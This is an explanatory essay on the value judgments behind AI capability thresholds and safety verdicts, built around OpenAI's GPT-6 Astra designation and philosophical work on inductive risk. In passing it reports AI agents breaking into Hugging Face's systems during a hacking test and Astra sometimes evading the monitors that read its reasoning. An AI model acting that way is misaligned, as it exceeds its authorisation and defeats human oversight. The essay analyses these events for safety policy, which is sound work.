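# Value judgments in how AI capability thresholds and safety test results are presented to the public

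## What are capability thresholds, and how do safety test results reach the public?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which they set beforehand, and announce whether the model has reached them. An announcement may rate a model "High" in biology or "Critical" in cybersecurity, and call its safeguards "sufficient" or the remaining risk "low". These verdicts are partly findings of fact, but they also depend on value judgments about which harms count, how much risk is too much, and whether it is worse to clear a dangerous model or to hold back a harmless one.

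### The terms

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had one, the Preparedness Framework, since December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model can do. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable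 probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Because risk also depends on who can use a model, a very capable one available to only a dozen vetted people may carry less risk than a weaker one that anybody can download.

Most developers use capability thresholds, though some rules use a cruder measure, the amount of computation that went into training. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" because abilities are easier to measure than risks and AI lacks the accident data that aviation has. The Forum adds that setting risk thresholds would require "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" among many parties. It doesn't say the same of capability thresholds, even though it defines them as abilities at which a model "may pose unacceptable levels of risk to society".

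A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, that is relevant to harm. Evaluators typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. One such test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty code and the fix and has to build a working attack.

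Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a stated alternative. If a novice with a chatbot gets further towards growing a dangerous virus than a novice with a search engine, the difference is the uplift. For biology, the question in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift" over the whole path to a weapon, where "counterfactual" refers to that comparison. The card's description of a protein-binding test uses "uplift" differently, to mean a gain in the model's own score, whether from biochemical knowledge or simple tricks.

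That card is an example of a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. NPR notes that details of how the developer reached the results can be scant. In a risk report, which is published periodically, a developer makes a case for how large the risks from its models are, given its safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports.

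### Where the practice came from, and who tests

The general pattern for managing risk comes from older industries. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the sequence that international standards share. Before measuring any risk, an organisation plans, which includes setting criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how bad each outcome would be, compares the results with its criteria, and reduces the risk until it meets them. Ziosi and colleagues also find that emerging AI safety practices often fit this pattern badly.

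Leading AI developers publicly committed to this practice at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to write their own thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The Frontier Model Forum refers readers to that clause for how to define a threshold.

They also do most of the testing. The best-resourced outside tester is probably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that had studied more than 30 systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates what models can do on their own. It takes no payment from the companies beyond access to unreleased models and free computing, but it has disclosed that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, NPR reports. SecureBio tests for biological abilities,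 and the security firm Irregular tests for hacking.

No law requires developers to give any of these people access to their models. For the model discussed next, SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days of testing before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

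### From a harm to a verdict: GPT-6 Astra

Several steps lead from a danger to a headline about it. Someone picks a harm to avoid and imagines a threat scenario, which is a way a model could cause that harm. Someone then writes a threshold for the ability the scenario would require. A test follows, then a verdict (the conclusion that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or that the risk is low), a public statement of the verdict, and news reports. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of autumn 2026, went through the later steps in four weeks, between 7 August and 3 September.

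*Harm and scenario.* OpenAI lists three catastrophic cyber scenarios in the system card: an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. The theft of one hospital's patient records is not on the list. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It considers two routes to harm, a malicious user and the model acting without authorisation. The second route had a precedent, since that summer OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experience therefore informed the list, but OpenAI still had to decide which disasters belong on it, because no measurement can settle that.

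OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build, without human intervention, zero-day exploits (working ways to use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means having extra defences. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told only the broad goal. Here too, OpenAI had nothing to measure when it set the threshold. It chose the wording, without attaching a number to "many", and other developers have chosen different wording.

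In its first statement about the Astra tests, on 7 August, OpenAI said that internal evaluations over the past few days, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude "last night" that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The post contains no scores. "Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence and leaves open whether Astra had reached Critical. Given that uncertainty, OpenAI decided to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

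*Further tests.* More evidence emerged over the following weeks, most of which is in the system card. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score, meaning that some of the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different known flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

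The trials against real products were the most telling, judging by the threshold's wording. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break a hardened browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it hints. Astra broke the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the shipped product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular's results differed slightly. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

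*Verdict.* In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company designated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level. The measurements were the scores and the two broken products. That they amounted to "many hardened real-world critical systems", in spite of Irregular's fully hardened targets, was a judgment, and OpenAI presents it as one: "all together", it wrote, the investigation had led it to that conclusion. For several biology tests OpenAI does publish a pass mark, which it calls an "indicative threshold". It set three of the newer ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and remarks each time that setting the mark is difficult. For the cyber tests it sets out no such marks. (How scores turn into verdicts in general is a large subject of its own.)

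OpenAI also reached a second verdict, which got less attention, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Some measurements supported this verdict too. In a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The tests cannot show whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI's leadership decided that, on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and both relied on a safeguards report. The public gets a summary of that report.

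### From the verdict to the headlines

OpenAI described the threshold in plainer language in its public statement. It wrote that, given the right tools and access, Astra can discover unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them, "without a person guiding each step". This is close to the first of the framework's two conditions but slightly softer. OpenAI replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step" and dropped the references to "critical" systems and "all severity levels". The plainer wording probably helps general readers, but it means that most people read a different version of the threshold from the one OpenAI applied.

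The release on 3 September began with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, and that it expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted. It chose to block some legitimate work rather than let more harmful use through.

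OpenAI released Astra with a long system card and a one-page summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The summary has seven points. The first is the Critical designation, and most of the others report improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, in words such as "significantly more robust" and "better aligned". According to the fifth, however, Astra had become harder to monitor, and under adversarial tests it could sometimes evade the systems that read its reasoning. On 9 September, six days after the launch coverage, OpenAI amended the card to add, among other things, that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

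News outlets emphasized different parts of this in their headlines. The trade site SecurityWeek led with the threshold and the evidence in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026). Axios led with the restriction in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), as did Semafor, in milder terms, in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Two days after its first story, Axios led with the company's claim about artificial general intelligence. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* was the most reassuring headline, although the site reported directly below it that the model can hide its reasoning from internal monitors.

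The text under the headlines repeatedly describes OpenAI's designation of a *capability* level as a level of *risk* or threat. Axios wrote that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk, Android Central wrote of a "threat level", and ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, told its readers that Astra was at the "highest cybersecurity risk level". OpenAI's position was that the capability was Critical but that safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. The Thai notice gives readers little indication that OpenAI considered the risk reduced.

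### After September

In early November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for security work. OpenAI also classed this model as Critical and at first offered it only to approved customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the determination quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for AI self-improvement, the ability to contribute to building better AI.

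Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that this time subscribers to several ChatGPT plans had access from the first day. GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but it still did not breach Irregular's fully protected targets. OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that it considers the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Models at the same level therefore had a staggered release in September and a broad one in November. The level requires OpenAI to have strong safeguards, and OpenAI then decides how widely to release a model based on its own judgment of those safeguards.

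About two weeks later, AISI published its own test, for which it had switched off the cyber safeguards. The task, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error started both models further inside the network than the researchers intended. AISI still thinks the results more likely understate than overstate the models' abilities, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The UNIAN headline, which says in Ukrainian that the model solved the hardest cyber task in five hours for $50, uses figures from the fastest run; the average was about 15 hours and $168.

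## Can a measurement of danger say what is unacceptable?

OpenAI's testers could count how often Astra refused a forbidden request, but deciding whether 91.5% was often enough requires a value judgment. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how fully measurements can be separated from such judgments.

William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a common starting point, defines a safe thing as one whose risks people judge acceptable. Scientists can measure or estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but deciding whether to accept the risk requires a value judgment. Two readers can therefore agree on every number in a system card and still disagree about whether the model is safe. Calling a risk "low" is also a value judgment if it means the risk is low enough to accept.

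Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on things other than the risk itself. Patients accept side effects from chemotherapy that they would not accept from a headache pill, because the benefit is greater. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued for assessing a technology's risks together with its benefits, and for counting the views of everyone who may be exposed when deciding which risks are acceptable.

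That refutes the claim that tests alone have shown a model to be safe, but not the more modest claim that evaluators could stick to establishing facts, such as whether a model is below a capability threshold, and leave it to someone else to say what is acceptable.

### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked this more modest claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that the usual arguments for values in science were weak. Scientists do rely on values when they choose what to study, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner wanted to find a value judgment inside the procedure itself, and argued as follows:

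1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgments.

The second step is hardly controversial. Douglas (2009), in the introduction to *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, also says that even the most successful science always leaves a gap between the evidence and the theory. Rudner illustrates the fourth step with two factory inspections. We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we are content with much less certainty before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The statistics could be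 identical in the two cases, and the standards differ only because the consequences of a mistake differ.

Rudner was analysing what accepting a hypothesis requires, and didn't claim that every scientist consciously weighs harms. An evaluator who never thinks about the consequences of error still applies some standard of evidence, perhaps the conventional 5% significance level, and that standard is more appropriate for some consequences than for others.

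The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. The claim that a model is below a threshold can be wrongly accepted, which is a false clearance, or wrongly rejected, which is a false alarm.

### Where the cut-off comes from

Arithmetic can show exactly how the decision depends on values. Suppose a developer must either restrict a model or release it, and let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the model is dangerous. R is what people lose if the developer restricts a harmless model (a false alarm), including the benefits they would have had from it. C is what people lose if the developer releases a dangerous model (a false clearance). Both are measured relative to the outcome of the right decision.

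| | Model is dangerous (probability p) | Model is harmless (probability 1 − p) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | R | (1 − p) × R |
| Release | C | 0 | p × C |

Restricting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × R < p × C. Adding p × R to both sides gives R < p × (R + C), and dividing by R + C gives the rule:

**restrict when p > R / (R + C)**

Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of danger is 5%. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/100, or 1%, and the developer should restrict the model. (In units of R, the expected loss is 0.95 from restricting and 4.95 from releasing.) If a false clearance is only 4 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%, and the developer should release the model, because the expected loss from releasing falls to 0.2 while the loss from restricting stays at 0.95. A further test would settle the disagreement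 between people who hold these two views only if it moved the probability below 1% or above 20%.

The rule can also be used to infer a value judgment from a decision. At a probability of 5%, the recommendation changes when C is 19 times R, so anyone who knowingly releases a model at that probability is acting as if a false clearance were at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if they have never thought about the ratio. The formula doesn't specify whose losses count in R and C, and deciding that is a further value judgment, probably a bigger one.

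All of this requires a defensible estimate of p. For cases where nobody has one, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome of releasing is C and that of restricting is R, so the developer restricts whenever C is larger than R, however unlikely the danger. As a general policy this is extremely pessimistic. OpenAI's pause in August, on the grounds that it could not rule out the Critical level, looks a bit like minimax reasoning, although an ordinary calculation with a low cut-off would have led to the same pause.

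### Can scientists just report the probability?

The formula suggests a division of labour in which scientists supply p and somebody else supplies R and C. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave essentially this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all.

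His reason was that how bad a mistake would be depends on what people do with the claim. A physician might want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus before inoculating children with it, and a veterinarian might want to know the same before inoculating pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus can't then serve both of them. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it's too strict for every use that needs less evidence. If the scientist instead tells both of them the probability, each can apply their own cut-off.

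I think it matters here that Jeffrey's objection is weakest where a claim has one fixed use.

In industrial quality control, as Jeffrey admitted, everyone knows which action depends on the verdict. A safety framework deliberately creates the same situation by tying the verdict to stronger safeguards, so Rudner's argument applies to threshold verdicts about as well as it does to drugs and belt buckles. Jeffrey's point applies again when people outside the company use the verdict, because a hospital's security team and a legislator may both rely on the word "Critical" for decisions in which errors have quite different consequences.

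Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He wrote that a scientist who announces that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the strongest against his own view and conceded that the difficulties "may be fatal" to it.

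Neither of them is entirely right. A person can be 5% confident of something without having a theory about what the correct confidence would be, so Rudner's answer doesn't show that *having* a probability involves values. But publishing one does, because evaluators who report 5% have decided that the estimate is good enough for others to rely on without another month of testing. Suppose their evidence supports anything from 2% to 10%. That imprecision is harmless if the cut-off is 20%, but it could change the verdict if the cut-off is 4%. To know whether the estimate is precise enough, they need at least a rough idea of R and C. Douglas argues similarly in her 2009 book that treating an uncertainty as unimportant is "always a moral judgment".

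### Choices inside the study

Even an evaluator who reported only numbers would have made choices in producing them. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces several such choices in research on whether dioxins, a class of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

Choosing a level of statistical significance involves a value judgment. In a study of dioxin, a strict level makes it harder to mistake chance for an effect of the chemical, but easier to miss a real effect. Too many false positives lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, and too many false negatives lead to underregulation, which harms public health. Researchers can reduce both kinds of error at once only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals. A two-year study of just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

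Her most striking example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They got different results each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree, so they voted and counted four votes as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after this reading.

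A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but probably miss some cancers, while one who calls them all malignant will do the reverse. The standard remedy is to hide each animal's dose from the pathologists, so that any bias affects all groups equally. This couldn't fully work here because the livers from the two higher-dose groups, which had most of the borderline cases, showed visible signs of poisoning.

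Then somebody has to interpret the results. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the untreated rats, which might mean that small doses are harmless. But with 50 rats in a group, the study could not have detected a 1% increase in cancer, which would be a disaster across a human population. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the US.

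This is a serious problem for Jeffrey's division of labour. He wanted to give the physician and the veterinarian a number and let each decide how bad an error would be, but the number may already reflect somebody else's caution, or lack of it. A regulator who applies a strict cut-off to a tumour rate can't tell whether the pathologists had already been strict. So Douglas's argument succeeds against the claim that evaluators "just report the results", at least where they don't show how the results would change under other reasonable choices. AI tests involve similar choices, such as how many attempts a model gets at a task.

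According to Douglas, values have little role when there is almost no chance of error, or when an error would affect nothing outside the laboratory. Her example of the second case is research on the coherence of atom beams.

### Hedging as a way out

Rudner and Douglas oppose the value-free ideal. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, describes the core of this ideal as the norm that scientists should, as far as possible, avoid significant "non-epistemic" value judgments when they make genuinely scientific choices. Non-epistemic values are moral or political, unlike values such as accuracy, which serve the pursuit of knowledge.

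*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) makes a democratic case for the ideal. Political decisions draw on scientific findings, so if scientists build their own moral views into those findings, a handful of experts ends up setting goals that elected institutions should set. People also use scientific findings in private decisions, which raises a similar worry about personal autonomy.

Betz grants that Rudner's argument is very strong if scientists have to accept or reject plain hypotheses, such as "dioxins are carcinogenic". He denies that they have to, because they can instead report a range, run several models, vary the significance level and show what changes, or say that an outcome is possible given what they know. In the dioxin case, they could publish the tumour counts under all three readings of the slides and the estimated risk both with and without a safe dose. Betz's real-life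 model is the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which distinguishes six states of knowledge. Scientists should say so when they understand a process poorly, and should give a full probability distribution only when their knowledge is at the top of the scale.

Douglas's objection that estimates of uncertainty are themselves uncertain doesn't worry him much. If an estimate of 5% is shaky, scientists can weaken it to a range, and if the range is shaky they can weaken that too, until what remains is as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic. It could still be wrong in principle, but policymakers don't worry about that sort of doubt. *Values Bias and Replicability* also recommends hedging, but its reason is that scientists with different values get inconsistent results when they make different methodological choices. The three readings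 of the rat livers make that worry easy to understand, although nobody has shown that values caused those differences.

Betz is right that scientists can nearly always find some informative statement that doesn't depend on how bad an error would be. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is close to being one. But someone still has to decide what to do when a risk cannot be ruled out. Hedging moves that value judgment from the evaluator to the decision-maker, which is what Betz wants in a democracy. When the same company employs both, however, the judgment stays inside the company.

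Avoiding value judgments by hedging also has practical limits. Betz acknowledges that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, and that very careful advice might lead to worse decisions or be ignored, though he finds little detailed evidence that it does. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of how they have to report their results. For example, an adviser who must choose one of five boxes on a form has limited room to hedge. These limits don't refute the value-free ideal as a goal, but they are a reason to doubt any evaluator who issues an unhedged verdict and claims to have achieved that ideal.

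### Separating assessment from management

American regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. By the early 1980s, critics were challenging federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and many other substances. Congress asked for a study of how to make the science behind such decisions more reliable and objective. One proposal was to put the scientists who assess risks and the officials who regulate those risks in separate organisations.

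The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Its chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment covers whether a substance harms health, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what the overall risk is. Risk management is the choice of what to do about that risk. The committee placed value judgments in risk management, including whether a risk is acceptable and whether the cost of controlling it is reasonable. The scheme resembles Jeffrey's, with assessors who estimate p and managers who set the cut-off.

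The committee itself explained why the line is hard to maintain. Assessments have gaps that the data can't fill, and at each one the assessor has to choose among several scientifically plausible "inference options". The clearest case is estimating the effects of low doses from those of high doses. Researchers give animals large doses to see any effect, while regulators care about the much smaller doses people encounter. In one example, five mathematical models fitted the same animal data about equally well but diverged at low doses, possibly by a lot. Biology rules out some models, but more data won't easily settle the choice among the rest. The largest study on record used 24,000 animals, and its designers set out only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators were often concerned with risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

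An assessor who picks the more cautious model has made part of the manager's decision, even if the two jobs are formally separate. The committee recommended no radical reorganisation because it judged that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising would not fix. Douglas went further in her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, and concluded that nobody can claim the assessment stage is value-free. *Practical Values and Uncertainty* reaches a compatible conclusion about regulatory science, that better data and methods are not enough because someone also has to decide whether too much regulation or too little would be the more acceptable mistake.

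The distinction is still useful because, without separate names for the two roles, a manager could not ask an assessor which inference options they chose and what results the others would have given.

### Value-laden, biased, arbitrary and false

A safety verdict is value-laden if it could change when someone weighs the possible harms differently while the evidence stays the same. Being value-laden doesn't make a verdict just an opinion. The drug inspector's verdict is value-laden in this sense, and few people would want the inspector to use the standard of evidence for belt buckles instead.

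Bias is a fault in how someone handles evidence. Douglas distinguishes an indirect role for values, in which they help determine how much evidence is enough, from a direct role, in which they replace evidence. She insists, following Hempel, that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. A developer that adopts a 1% cut-off because it fears a pandemic is making a value judgment, but one that lowers its estimate from 5% to 0.5% because the launch is next week is biased. Moving the cut-off after seeing the result is harder to classify, and it is also harder to detect unless the developer stated the cut-off beforehand. Rudner thought objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, because nobody can control the ones they make unconsciously.

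A value-laden choice needn't be arbitrary. Betz calls a choice arbitrary when evidence and logic don't settle it, but he adds that moral reasons can still support it. He also imagines a scientist who makes a difficult methodological choice by rolling a die. That choice really is arbitrary, and it's hard to say which values it expresses.

Finally, a verdict that depends on value judgments can still be true. Astra may well fully meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, even though OpenAI had to judge how many broken systems count as "many". It can also be reasonable to restrict a model that turns out to be harmless. If a developer's estimates are accurate and it restricts every model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous, it will restrict, on average, 19 harmless models for each dangerous one. Someone who thinks a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should restrict all 20.

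## What value choices go into writing a capability threshold?

A developer writing a capability threshold has to decide in advance much of what the cut-off formula leaves open, including whose losses count and how large they must be. Companies have decided differently, so these choices are easiest to see by comparing their frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of three companies: OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025, and Anthropic's, which changed several times between February and April 2026. OpenAI still applied its 2025 cyber wording to Astra in September 2026.

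### Which harms count

Most companies watch for only a few kinds of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas, typically from a list of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. OpenAI doesn't track manipulation, so it has no threshold for a model that becomes extremely good at persuading people to give up their savings.

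OpenAI and Meta publish conditions for adding a danger to the list. It has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new (not already possible with existing tools), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Two of these conditions exclude whole classes of harm, though they sound technical. "Measurable" rules out any danger that nobody yet knows how to test for, however severe. "Instantaneous or irremediable" rules out slow damage that people could in principle repair, so job losses that built up over ten years would probably not qualify, even if they hurt more people than a large cyberattack. There are decent reasons to keep the list short, since a threshold is of little use without a test, but neither company explains why the dangers it left out fail the conditions.

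Cohere, a smaller developer, says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and AI that copies itself, because studies of how likely these are remain "limited in their methodological maturity". This is a choice about the burden of proof. Excluding a danger until there is good evidence for it makes sense if a false alarm is worse than missing a real danger. Someone more worried about missing a real danger would include it until there is good evidence against it.

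Companies that agree on a risk area can still disagree about what belongs in it. Meta counts widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among its catastrophic cyber outcomes, but none of OpenAI's three cyber scenarios for Astra is similar. All twelve companies score 10% or less for having a process to find kinds of risk not yet listed.

### How bad, and how likely

OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at the largest AI developers, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues give the same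 figures for New York's RAISE Act. xAI's threshold is close to those in the two laws, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for the number of people harmed and 200 times California's for financial damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Ziosi and colleagues mention a far stricter example of a safety goal, that no single failure should cause any loss of life.

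Each of these thresholds also implies a dollar value per casualty, because it treats a number of casualties and a sum of damage as equally serious. That value is $20 million in California ($1 billion divided by 50), $10 million at xAI and, on the same reading as before, $100 million at OpenAI. This is a judgment about what a life is worth, although probably nobody chose the figures with that in mind, and round numbers are convenient. Anterola and colleagues count biological harm in casualties partly to avoid making such a judgment.

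A risk tolerance, the amount of risk someone is willing to bear, includes both the severity of a harm and its probability. Stelling and colleagues give the example of accepting less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies states anything like this. Two companies could both use OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if one accepted a 1-in-100 chance per year of 2,000 deaths, or 20 expected deaths a year, and the other accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance, or 0.2 expected deaths a year.

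The table gives each company's overall score and its scores on three narrower items. "Setting a tolerance" combines several criteria, including whether the company states its tolerance in numbers and how it chose that tolerance. "Tolerance in words" requires only a clear description of what the company wants to avoid.

| Company | Overall | Setting a tolerance | Tolerance in words | Consulting the public or regulators |
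|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 75% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 10% | 0% |

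Google DeepMind received its 10% in the last column for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves consulting the public. As far as the frameworks show, no company asked the people who would bear the risk how much of it to accept.

The scores have some limitations, although these do little to explain a column of zeros. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They acknowledge that the grading involves judgment, that the standard is aspirational for such a young industry, and that SaferAI, the organisation where they did the work, helped write G42's framework. They also scored an Anthropic policy from May 2025 that the company has since replaced.

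### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and the developer picks the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is based on how much a model helps "novice" actors compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards against help that went far beyond "other available tools", which by then included rival chatbots. Meta commits to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.

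Suppose a novice team's chance of making a biological weapon was 1% in 2021 and each new generation of models adds one percentage point. After five generations the chance is 6%, six times what it was. Comparing the newest model with the 2021 baseline captures this whole increase, while comparing it with its predecessor captures only the rise from 5% to 6%. Using the second comparison, every developer could truthfully have called its own contribution small.

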